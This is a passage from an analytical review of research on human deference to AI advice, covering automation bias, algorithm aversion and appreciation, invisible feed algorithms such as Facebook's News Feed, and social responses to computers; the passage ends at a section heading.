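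Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person deliberately hands over one part of a task, as with a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest. They also distinguish it from automation bias, which they take to concern particular errors, whereas surrender is a broader disposition to stop deliberating. Surrender differs little, however, from what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, which also involves accepting an output without consulting available evidence.

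Their theory adds a "System 3", artificial cognition outside the brain, to the fast intuition and slow deliberation that psychologists call Systems 1 and 2. Wharton Executive Education (2026), presenting the work to managers, reports their view that System 3 influences today's decisions as much as the other two. The experiments show only that accuracy on seven puzzles rises and falls with the quality of the advice. A theory with two systems and a source of advice would also predict this.

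People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. This is likely to be the most quoted figure, but it probably overstates the chatbot's influence. The wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people without the chatbot already got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some of those who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is smaller than the gain from correct advice. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people would solve about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it.

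In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but no more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 74.6% without the limit. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed 92.2% of its correct answers, compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Because Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, it is unclear how much each contributed.

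Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check values for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect. Participants accepted more wrong values if they had to supply a correction whenever they marked a value as wrong, as one would expect if people were saving effort. Attitudes towards AI, surveyed beforehand, predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did, with sceptics catching more of the errors.

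### Pathologists and physicians

Film trivia and puzzles may not reveal much about professionals working in their own field. Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with 28 pathology experts is more relevant, but its 7% rate of automation bias needs explanation.

Each expert assessed 20 images with the AI system's help, giving 560 estimates. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. By that standard, experts abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong AI advice in 38 of the 560 cases, or about 7%.

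The denominator of the 7% figure includes all the images on which the system was right and could not have misled anyone, so the chance that an expert gives way when the system is wrong must be higher. But no group of experts repeated the task without the system. Some of the 38 cases may be due to chance, because people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give one answer above 25% and one below.

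The experts had only ten seconds for half the images. These errors were equally frequent with and without the time limit, at 19 in 280, but the limit seemed to make them worse. The mistaken estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 points without it, although 19 cases in each group is not many. The experts also moved further towards the system's estimates when they were short of time. Even so, their ten-second estimates were more accurate on average with the system than without it, with errors of 12.2 and 15.3 points respectively. A laboratory manager could reasonably keep using the system but be concerned about the time pressure.

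In another study, physicians could discover for themselves that an AI system was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) analysed the responses of 223 people who said they worked as doctors, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another, after excluding those who failed control questions. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A meaningless label, supposedly from an AI system, described half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

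In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the treatment and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The doctors rated the treatment's effectiveness on a 100-point scale, and the right answer was 50 for both groups. They treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated the treatment at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the treatment, so it had no effect and the right answer was zero. The doctors treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the treatment at 67.6 and 47.2.

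Because the doctors acted on the labels, they did not get the evidence they needed to question them. A doctor who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment the average doctor left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway. The doctors still rated the drug at nearly 50 for that group, on average.

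That last mistake probably has little to do with AI. People often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened without it, which Vinas and colleagues call an illusion of causality. The effect of the labels is the difference of about 20 points between the two groups' ratings. Neither experiment included labels from a human, so they can't show whether it matters that the labels came from an AI system. The same team had earlier found a similar pattern among members of the public, with false labels that it had not explicitly presented as the work of AI.

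Vinas and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate bias from adaptive behaviour. Doctors learn to follow validated classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and because the disease was invented, they had no medical knowledge to check the label against. The researchers reply that the recovery rates should have been reason enough, at least by the time the doctors rated the treatment. This is fair for the second experiment. In the first, however, doctors had seen almost no untreated patients in one of the groups, and a doctor who began with reasonable confidence in the labels would have needed a lot of contrary evidence to abandon them entirely.

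### When people rely too little

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Some studies have found the opposite tendency.

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. According to Beck and colleagues, this happens even when the algorithm outperforms humans overall. People also forgive a human adviser more readily for similar mistakes. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", a tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm. Rosbach and colleagues report that the average weight of advice in that work was about 0.45, compared with a typical figure of about 0.3 for advice in general.

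The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail, and people who have seen no failures have less reason to distrust it. Losing trust in an algorithm after it makes errors is a mistake only if trust falls further than the errors justify, or further than it would for a human with the same record.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how far reliance falls when people see a current type of AI tool make errors. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

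A participant who expects the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she has seen, and who cares only about her average winnings, should bid up to 45 cents after one failure (0.9 × 50), 35 after three and 25 after five. The actual bids were lower throughout, and furthest below this benchmark for the best tool. But they fell by only six cents between one failure and five, while the benchmark falls by 20. Participants were reluctant to rely on the tool at the outset, and then underreacted to its errors. Some of the reluctance may have been sensible, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and might have doubted their own skill, or they might have disliked gambling.

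Professionals can undervalue good advice too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions about patients' X-rays and found the predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own readings. They also treated the two as more independent than they were, although both drew on the same image. A second opinion adds less when it rests on the same evidence, so a radiologist can underweight the software in general and still give too much weight to its agreement with her.

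In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a later study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) again found that people responded too little to AI predictions. They attribute this largely to participants' overconfidence in the precision of their own information. But participants also put in less effort when the AI prediction was confident. The same people thus showed both underweighting and a sign of automation bias, which are usually presented as opposite failings that call for opposite remedies.

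People may also follow advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more inclined to follow advice when it matched a stereotype about the assessed person's group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it was no stronger for algorithmic advice than for human advice.

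Selective adherence comes up most often in discussions of officials, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find it when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that the civil servants were more alert because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. This is plausible, but they proposed the explanation after an unexpected result, so it still needs to be tested. If selective adherence is real, an average rate of reliance could conceal it. An official who follows half of all recommendations, for example, might mainly follow the ones that confirm a prejudice.

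### The same mark from a colleague or a machine

Most of these experiments cannot show whether people defer to AI in particular or to any suggestion. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two by changing only the stated source of a suggestion. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to either a colleague or an AI grader. A list beside the exercise stated which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was harsh, while others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was lenient.

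Among teachers who saw the harsh mark, final marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark when the proposal was attributed to a colleague and 1.58 points when it was attributed to the AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. The unadjusted difference is about 14%. With the lenient mark, the gaps were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

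The teachers therefore deferred more to the AI than to a colleague, but only when the AI's mark was strict. Nearly half of them used AI tools weekly, but on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade. Their stated views on AI grading were a poor guide to how they treated an AI's mark.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the result to perceived competence, arguing that teachers took the AI grader's harshness as a sign of competence and so left its mark unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the algorithm as less competent than the human colleague in both scenarios, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been partly justifying their choices. The effect of the label is therefore better established than the reason for it. Strictness also does not always make an AI system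 more credible. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected AI judgements that were both confident and accusatory.

Most of the teachers' failure to correct harsh marks had nothing to do with AI. An uncorrected mark would have been three points from the fair one. When the harsh mark came from a colleague, teachers who had a list of right and wrong answers still ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark. The AI label added another 0.2 or 0.3 points. A study that tested only the AI label could easily have reported the whole gap as automation bias.

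### When following the software is the better policy

Suppose the hospital's software now checks whether each of 100 applicants meets the formal requirements for the job. Every CV contains the right answer, but the rules are fiddly and Daniel is in a hurry. Eighty applicants trained in the country and twenty trained abroad. The software correctly judges 78 of the first group and 12 of the second. Daniel, judging quickly by himself, gets 60 of the first group and 15 of the second right.

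| Policy | Trained in the country (80) | Trained abroad (20) | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel always judges for himself | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Daniel always follows the software | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Daniel follows the software except for applicants trained abroad | 78 | 15 | 93 |

If Daniel always follows the software, he makes ten commission errors. If he ignores it, he makes no commission errors, because he isn't acting on its advice, but he makes 25 errors of his own. An investigator who looked only at commission errors would recommend ignoring the software, even though Daniel would then misjudge fifteen more people.

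If all he knows is the two overall rates, 90% and 75%, he isn't biased if he always follows the software, because that is the best policy available to him, even with its ten errors. But if, like the loan officer with the irregular earner, he knows that the software does badly with one group, or could easily have found out, he should use the third policy. It gets three more applicants right and cuts his commission errors from ten to two.

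The time that checking takes also matters. Suppose a careful check takes six minutes and always gives the right answer. Checking the twenty applicants trained abroad takes two hours and corrects eight of the software's errors. Checking the other eighty takes eight hours and corrects two. A panel with two hours to spare should spend them on the first group. Whether it should find another eight hours for the rest depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and an unregistered nurse could do enough harm to justify it.

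Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal when the system is statistically superior. The word "surrender" therefore covers both a sensible policy and a failure of judgement, and their main measures, accuracy and the rate at which people follow advice, cannot always distinguish the two.

### Telling bias from reasonable reliance

How much people rely on advice should depend only on information about how good it is. One experiment comes close to a clean test of this. It used a task like the one in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, where participants classified simulated tissue samples by the proportions of dark and light cells. A fictitious AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 samples but was always wrong about the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. Anyone who looked closely at those ten could see that the AI's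 answer didn't match the cells.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, some participants learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and others nothing about its accuracy. When its advice was wrong, the first group made errors in 13% of cases in the first phase of the experiment, the second in 20% and the third in 29%. The third group might reasonably have behaved differently because it had less information. But the first two groups had the same information in different words, so a difference between them cannot come from sensible estimates of the AI's accuracy and is good evidence that something else affects how closely people look.

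All three groups were still right about most of these samples, even though the AI was wrong about every one.

Changes in people's behavior when money is at stake are harder to interpret. When Marcoccia and colleagues offered ten cents per answer, people consulted the AI less and were right more often, which shows that they could have done better without the payment. But saving effort when nothing depends on the answer isn't a bias. The people who kept answering at a loss of six cents a question are better evidence of bias, though even they may have believed that the AI was usually right. Feedback after each question would have corrected that belief, but the experiments did not provide it.

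A fuller test would first let people learn how often the aid is right about each type of case, as Daniel might learn about foreign qualifications, and would fix what they lose by checking and by making an error. The experimenters could then work out the best policy in advance and see whether people rely on the aid too much or too little. They would also record whether participants opened the contrary evidence, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not do. A second group would get the same advice from a human with the same record of accuracy. If people relied too much on both advisers, that would suggest a general tendency to follow advice too readily. Only reliance on the AI beyond that on the human would be a bias towards automation.

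With forty minutes for the hiring panel's task, Daniel might well be reasonable to accept most of the software's ranking without opening every CV. But voting to interview the unregistered applicant would not be reasonable, because he had already seen the gap and no record of past accuracy could make up for it.

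## Algorithmic invisibility: influence that goes unperceived

Participants in most of the experiments on deference knew they were getting advice and believed it came from an AI system. Daniel knows neither when the personnel office forwards the hospital's list without mentioning the software, but the order of the names still affects how he reads the CVs.

### Four meanings of the phrase

"Algorithmic invisibility" can mean that people do not know an algorithm is operating, as in Daniel's case, but writers also use this and similar phrases for other conditions.

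A ranking system can make people or their posts invisible to others. The media scholar Taina Bucher wrote in 2012 about a "threat of invisibility" on Facebook, where hardly anyone sees a low-ranked post. The fifty applicants whom the hospital's software did not pass to the panel are invisible in this sense, even if the panel knows about the software.

An algorithm can also be opaque, meaning that people cannot tell how it works. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons for this: companies keep trade secrets, most people lack the technical background, and machine learning is complicated in itself. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) lists much the same reasons. Users also never see the mines and underpaid workers behind AI that Crawford describes.

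People's unawareness of the algorithm is the only form of invisibility that competes with automation bias as an explanation of influence. Even if the panel learned everything about the mines, Daniel would have no reason to read the list differently. People can defer to an opaque adviser in the way that automation bias describes. The ranking excluded fifty applicants, but their exclusion doesn't explain why Daniel prefers the names at the top of the remaining ten. His ignorance of the software could explain that preference, because he can't make allowances for a ranking he doesn't know about.

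Not knowing that an algorithm exists is different from not knowing how it works (opacity), though the two are easily confused. Eslami and Karahalios (2017), in *Investigating Users’ Understanding of Invisible Algorithms and Designing around It*, describe algorithms as black boxes that prevent users from understanding how they work "or even their existence". But users who are told that an algorithm exists may still not know how it works.

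### The posts that Facebook left out

The best-known study of this kind of unawareness concerns Facebook's News Feed, which shows each user a selection of what friends and followed pages have posted. In *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues asked 40 users to imagine that a friend had shared a story with all her friends, then asked whether it would appear in their own feeds. Twenty-five of them (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left anything out. When they missed a friend's story, they thought they had scrolled past it too quickly or not logged in often enough.

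The researchers then used their program, FeedVis, to show participants what their feeds had left out. One screen displayed everything a participant's friends had posted over a period of up to a week beside the posts that had appeared in the feed. Another sorted friends by how much of what they posted had appeared there.

Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised at how much longer the full column was. Eleven discovered that they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had assumed that these friends didn't post, and a few thought the friends had left Facebook. The participant whose words became the paper's title had never seen anything from one friend and had concluded that the two weren't close. This participant later stopped using Facebook, saying that it felt like being lied to.

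Nineteen people, including some who had known about the filter, were dissatisfied or angry about what they had missed. One found a post from a friend who needed support and said she would have replied to it. When participants could rearrange the results, they moved 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of a sample of posts. These figures are not strictly comparable, because there were three categories for friends and two for posts. Many of the hidden posts were birthday wishes and exchanges between other people. By the end of the session, 21 of the 40 had come to appreciate the filter.

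Thirty participants answered a follow-up email two to six months later. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and 21 had started trying to influence what it showed them. One felt "less snubbed" when her posts got little response, because she now knew that many of her friends might not have seen them.

Even if the 40 participants had been a random sample, a result of 62.5% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 47% to 76%. They were instead recruited from around Champaign, Illinois, and about half worked or studied at the university there. Eslami and colleagues' conclusion that users clearly benefit from knowing about the filter is too strong, because the study had no comparison group that stayed unaware, and the anger came from finding out. The evidence of mistaken beliefs is stronger, because participants had formed opinions about real friends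 that the friends' own posts contradicted.

### When there is no adviser to doubt

Suppose a friend posts 20 times in a month and the feed shows two of them. Someone who thinks the feed shows everything will conclude that the friend posted twice, while someone who knows it shows one in ten of this friend's posts can divide 2 by 0.1 to get 20.

The error can also go the other way. Eslami and colleagues mention earlier research in which Facebook users blocked new mothers because they thought the women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures actually appeared so often because they were popular with other users.

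The strongest case for algorithmic invisibility rests on this kind of inference. The person who counts two posts has reasoned properly from what is on the screen, and rereading the feed more carefully would show only the same two. The students in the flight simulator, by contrast, could look at the gauges and knew why they might need to. A Facebook user could visit each friend's page to check for missing posts, but has no reason to if nothing seems missing.

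People also can't consciously trust an adviser they don't know exists. The two usual explanations of automation bias, that people overtrust the aid and that they use it to save effort, both require some belief about the aid. Daniel imagines that a colleague ordered the list. He may well trust that colleague, and this could lead him to the same vote, but his opinion of software doesn't affect his vote.

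Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, cite research on Facebook users who did not know about the filter and on people who used KnowMe, a program that inferred personality traits from social media posts. The KnowMe users were aware that a program was assessing them, and they quickly accepted its assessment over their own opinion of themselves. One remarked, "that's who the system says I am".

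The accounts therefore predict different results if the personnel office tells Daniel about the software. Automation bias implies that he will follow the order of names more closely than before if he thinks highly of such software. If invisibility was the problem, he should follow the order less, because he can now correct for the software's influence. Experiments on disclosure provide evidence about which happens.

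*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) describes several ways people overlook a system's choices. An interface may silently hide information, which makes it very hard for users to recover from a choice they would have disagreed with. A small change may occur away from where the user is looking on the screen. People may also mistake a choice for a plain fact, or stop noticing it because the system makes the same one every time. The order of the hospital's list could easily pass for a plain fact, since any list has to be in some order.

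Even people who supervise a system may not realise that it contains an algorithm. Katell and colleagues recall their earlier research in Seattle, where city staff had to implement a law on surveillance technology. The staff considered none of the technologies algorithmic, although several used machine learning for tasks such as facial recognition. They focused on privacy and what data the systems collected. Staff who don't think of a system as algorithmic are unlikely to ask how often its algorithm is wrong, so the human oversight required by the law left out one of the main risks.

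### How many people know

National surveys give a better idea of how common unawareness is. In *Kjennskap til algoritmer* ("awareness of algorithms"), Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021) compared surveys of 1,558 Norwegians in 2016 and 1,624 in 2018. The surveys asked how familiar people were with the use of algorithms to present recommendations, advertisements and content online, and gave examples such as Spotify and YouTube.

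| Share reporting no awareness of algorithms | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 58.2% | 40.6% |
| Men | 53.0% | 33.5% |
| Women | 63.5% | 47.9% |
| Aged 15–29 | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| Aged 30–49 | 48.3% | 25.7% |
| Aged 50 and over | 77.5% | 59.7% |
| No higher education | 64.1% | 46.2% |
| Long higher education | 35.7% | 23.9% |

Unawareness fell by 17.6 percentage points in two years. The surveys don't show why, but Gran and colleagues suspect that the European Union's new data-protection rules contributed, along with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Both were in the news in spring 2018.

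Some of the change could be in vocabulary. As Gran and colleagues point out, people may know that Spotify picks songs to suit them without knowing the word "algorithm", in which case the survey would understate their awareness. Others may claim to know more than they do. This could also explain part of the gap between men and women, which widened from 10.5 points to 14.4. The review *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin et al., 2024) calls for standard measures that combine what people think they know with what they actually know.

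This lack of awareness extended beyond Norway. Grzymek and Puntschuh drew on a representative European survey and found that nearly half the population did not know what algorithms were or that they were already widely used. All these figures predate ChatGPT, and people probably know more today. According to *Exploring social media users’ experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (2025), platforms including Instagram and LinkedIn have also started telling users why certain posts appear.

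However, knowing how algorithms work in general may not help someone much in noticing a particular one. Daniel could explain very well how Spotify recommends songs and still think a colleague had made the hospital's list.

### What app reviews leave out

*The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026), a more recent study, suggests that most people still overlook AI. Kraishan collected 1,484,633 American reviews of 422 mobile apps from January 2024 to January 2025. Of these apps, 200 (47.4%) had AI features, according to their descriptions, release notes and news reports. Kraishan searched the reviews for 74 terms, such as "machine learning", "GPT" and "smart reply", and found that 11.9% mentioned AI. He concludes that AI often works without users noticing it.

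The comparison exaggerates the gap, because more than half the apps had no AI for reviewers to mention. Among reviews of apps that had AI, 23.7% mentioned it. Even this figure is a poor measure of awareness, because a reviewer complaining about crashes or the subscription price may know about the AI and see no reason to mention it. Some of the apps were AI chatbots, whose users could hardly have overlooked the AI. Kraishan recognises the problem and proposes interviews to find out whether reviewers are unaware of AI, don't think of the features as AI or don't consider it relevant.

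Kraishan also argues that people rate apps badly because they recognise the AI, not because of the AI itself. AI apps averaged 3.28 stars and the others 3.87, a gap of 0.59. Controlling for whether each review mentioned AI reduced the gap to 0.48, so these mentions explain about a fifth of it. The gap reversed, to an advantage of 0.41 stars for the AI apps, only when he added other controls, including review length and the number of reviews.

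The data are also inconsistent. Kraishan gives average ratings for six categories of app, and when these are weighted by the number of reviews, AI apps have the higher average, at about 3.7 stars to 3.3. His stated limit of 1,000 reviews per app would allow 422,000 reviews in total, or 844,000 if it applied to each of the two app stores separately. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the results on ratings deserve little weight. The count of mentions may be sound, but it is mainly evidence of what people choose to write about.

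### Susser's argument about habit

The philosopher Daniel Susser gives a reason to doubt that invisibility will matter less if public awareness keeps rising. His paper *Invisible Influence*, which he presented in January 2019, is about technology that people use every day and no longer notice.

Susser starts from the idea that the setting of a choice affects what people choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this setting a "choice architecture", and their best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is at eye level. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for every customer. Websites and apps can do this, using data on each person's preferences and weaknesses. He calls such systems adaptive choice architectures.

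He then adds a claim about attention from the philosophy of technology. Martin Heidegger observed that a person using a hammer attends to the nail, and examines the hammer only if it fails to drive the nail in. Similarly, people who are used to a phone attend to their messages and pictures rather than to the phone itself. The designer Don Norman thought digital tools should be invisible in this way, because people want to get on with what they are doing.

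Susser accepts that this makes tools pleasant to use, but thinks it also leaves people open to manipulation, which he defines as a hidden influence on someone's decisions. People who do not notice an influence cannot challenge it. They may also act for reasons they don't understand and so cannot endorse, which is why he regards manipulation as a threat to their autonomy. He leaves open whether manipulation would still be wrong if it made people better off.

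One of his examples is the fitness app Garmin Connect. When a user had walked less than usual, the app showed a graph of the decline and a list of healthy work habits that included an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Another is Uber, which used to show drivers a coloured map of demand and the exact extra fares on offer. In October 2015 it removed the fares but kept the colours. Drivers who had learned to head for the red areas could still do so, but they no longer knew what they would earn there.

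The Uber example fits automation bias at least as well as invisibility. The drivers knew about the app, were looking at the map, and relied on it because it had been informative before. They could not see how much extra they would earn, if anything, but that is different from not knowing that an algorithm is involved.

The hammer is also an imperfect comparison, because someone who has stopped noticing it can still look at it and see what it does. A Garmin user who studies the screen can see the advertisement, but not what the app showed other people or why the advertisement appeared at that moment. Habit may explain why people don't look, but even those who do can learn little, because each user sees only their own version of the app. This makes Susser's conclusion more plausible, although it depends less on habit than he suggests.

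Susser's argument establishes that people are vulnerable to such systems, but not how far the systems change their choices. For example, he discusses Cambridge Analytica, which sent voters political advertisements tailored to their personalities, but does not claim that the advertisements worked.

### People who know about the feed

The fifteen participants who already knew about Facebook's filter did not entirely escape its influence, which suggests that the influence does not depend only on people's ignorance of the algorithm. They too were dissatisfied when they saw what it had left out, and they said they had learned things from FeedVis that they could not learn from Facebook itself. One had about 900 friends and felt that only 30 or so ever appeared in his feed. He said he knew that something was going on but not what it was. To correct his impression of a particular friend, he would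 have needed to know what share of that friend's posts the feed showed him.

People fill such gaps with theories. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* reports on interviews with 40 Facebook users and identifies ten "folk theories" about how the feed works. Eslami and colleagues describe participants who commented on their own posts so that more people would see them, or stopped interacting with certain friends to keep those friends' posts out of the feed. They also mention teenagers who put product names in their posts because they believed that Facebook ranked commercial words higher.

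The feed influenced these people because they knew about it. The teenagers would not have written about products if they had thought every friend saw every post. Bucher's threat of invisibility likewise can only worry people who know that a ranking exists. Becoming aware of an algorithm may therefore free people from one kind of influence but expose them to another.

Some responses may not depend on knowledge. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that people who fully understand what a social robot is may still be unable to resist becoming attached to it, just as viewers become attached to film characters they know are not real. Their argument concerns robots with bodies, which seem to provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen, so it may apply only weakly to a news feed.

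A defender of the invisibility account could reply that these people know the feed is filtered, but not how the filtering has affected their opinion of a friend. This is true, but it makes the account much broader. The Greek teachers who marked with an AI grader's suggestion knew about the AI, and probably did not know how much its label had affected them. If ignorance of the effect counts as algorithmic invisibility, then their behaviour is an example of it, and so is most automation bias. Limiting the term to cases where people do not know about the algorithm keeps the two accounts distinct, but leaves its influence on people who do know to be explained in some other way.

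### Invisible to whom

Whether people notice an algorithm also depends on what they are doing with it. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, studied a computer system built for geneticists in many places who worked on the same species of worm. They treated infrastructure as relative to its users and their purposes, so that one person's infrastructure can be another person's obstacle. In an example from Star and Geoffrey Bowker, which appears in New Alphabet School's *Scaffolding Hard and Soft*, a railway engineer can treat the rails as infrastructure only when she is a passenger, because at work she has to think about them.

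Katell and colleagues apply the same idea to algorithms, and the Facebook study supports it. Seven of the 40 participants managed a Facebook page or group, and Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. All seven knew about the filter, as did everyone who used Facebook more than 20 times a day. Nobody who only read the feed and never posted knew about it, and neither did any of the six people who had never changed its settings. Years on Facebook and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues infer that people learn about the filter by actively engaging with it, although some may have started changing the settings because they already knew.

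Star and Ruhleder also held that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down, as when a server fails or a flood washes away a bridge. This matches Heidegger's example of the hammer, but people are unlikely to discover a filter this way, because when a feed leaves out a friend's bad news, the screen still fills with other posts and nothing seems broken. A slow page may make people think about their internet connection, as Susser notes, but not about the ranking. The participants who had worked out that Facebook filtered their feeds mostly did so by noticing that some friends appeared far more often than others.

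*Now You See It* (2021) questions more generally how much people learn from breakdowns. It contrasts the view that a technology works because of its design with the view that it works because people constantly maintain and repair it. On the second view, a breakdown reveals the technology only to its users, because the people who maintain it could already see it. In the hospital, whoever set up the personnel office's software knows that it ranked the applicants, even if Daniel never finds out.

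*How Do Social Media Algorithms Appear?* (2025) goes further, using phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience, to argue that algorithms are "inherently relational processes" that unfold over time as people use a platform, rather than sealed boxes behind the screen. Awareness can begin as a vague feeling and develop into an explicit theory. The man with 900 friends, who sensed that something was going on, seems to have been somewhere in between, so a survey that sorts people into aware and unaware would have difficulty classifying him.

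These writers all use "relational" for any connection between a person and a system. Yan and colleagues use it more narrowly, for interactions with an AI system that takes part in the conversation, as Robin does. A news feed does not take part in a conversation, so calling it relational does not make the invisibility account relational in this narrower sense.

The contrast between "perceptual" and "relational" explanations is less sharp than Yan and colleagues suggest. Their own experiment involves both, since people were poor at recognising AI teammates whose manner nevertheless affected the group. On Facebook, people failed to perceive a filter and, as a result, made mistakes about their friends.

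## Relational accounts: influence through social dealings with AI

A news feed can mislead people about their friends, but it doesn't talk to them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that some social media users personify "The Algorithm", but most feel no deep relationship with it, however much data it has about them. They think chatbots are different because chatbots give social cues, such as greetings and jokes, and because people perceive them as the source of a message and not just a channel for it. On the hiring panel, the software that ranked the applicants resembles the feed, while Robin, which questions Ines in the thread, is more like a chatbot.

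Relational accounts start from this kind of participation. Researchers have developed at least four versions, and evidence against one may not count against the others. One holds that people apply social rules to machines without meaning to. Another treats an AI system as a group member that can change the group's norms. A third concerns the bonds that people form through repeated use, and a fourth concerns the conduct that a role such as tutor or adviser calls for.

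### Social rules applied to machines

Reeves and Nass (1996) argue that people's dealings with computers, television and new media are "fundamentally social and natural", just like dealings in real life. They introduce this thesis, which they call the media equation, with the example of a phone call asking a reader how she liked a book. She will probably say it was fine if the author is calling, but she may be less kind if someone else is.

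Nass and his colleagues had already tested the idea with a computer in place of the author. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes their 1994 experiment. A computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture and then gave them a 12-question test. When it scored the test, it told every student that they had got the same eight questions right, whatever they had answered, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer's performance, some on the same machine and others on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, with about ten students in each group.

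The computer had few features that might invite courtesy. It had no voice or face, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I". Ratings given on the same machine also varied less, which Nass and his colleagues took as a sign of white lies because they expected honest opinions to vary more than polite ones.

Reeves and Nass explained such results by evolution. For most of human history, only living creatures behaved socially, so people could safely respond to social behaviour automatically. Computers now produce some of the same cues, which set off the same responses. Reeves and Nass distinguished this from anthropomorphism, the conscious belief that a thing has human characteristics. Someone can be polite to a computer while knowing that it has no feelings. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, wrote that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers",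 including gender stereotypes. Researchers call this the "computers are social actors" thesis, or CASA.

People still apply to AI the gender stereotypes they applied to computers in the 1990s. Yasseri and colleagues describe a recent experiment in which teams worked under managers presented as human or AI, and as male, female or of no stated gender. Participants who did not receive an award judged the female AI managers particularly harshly.

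Social rules can also change how much work people do for a computer. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer, and that they worked longer and did better work for it. Returning a favour in this way is not an omission or commission error.

### An AI system as a member of the group

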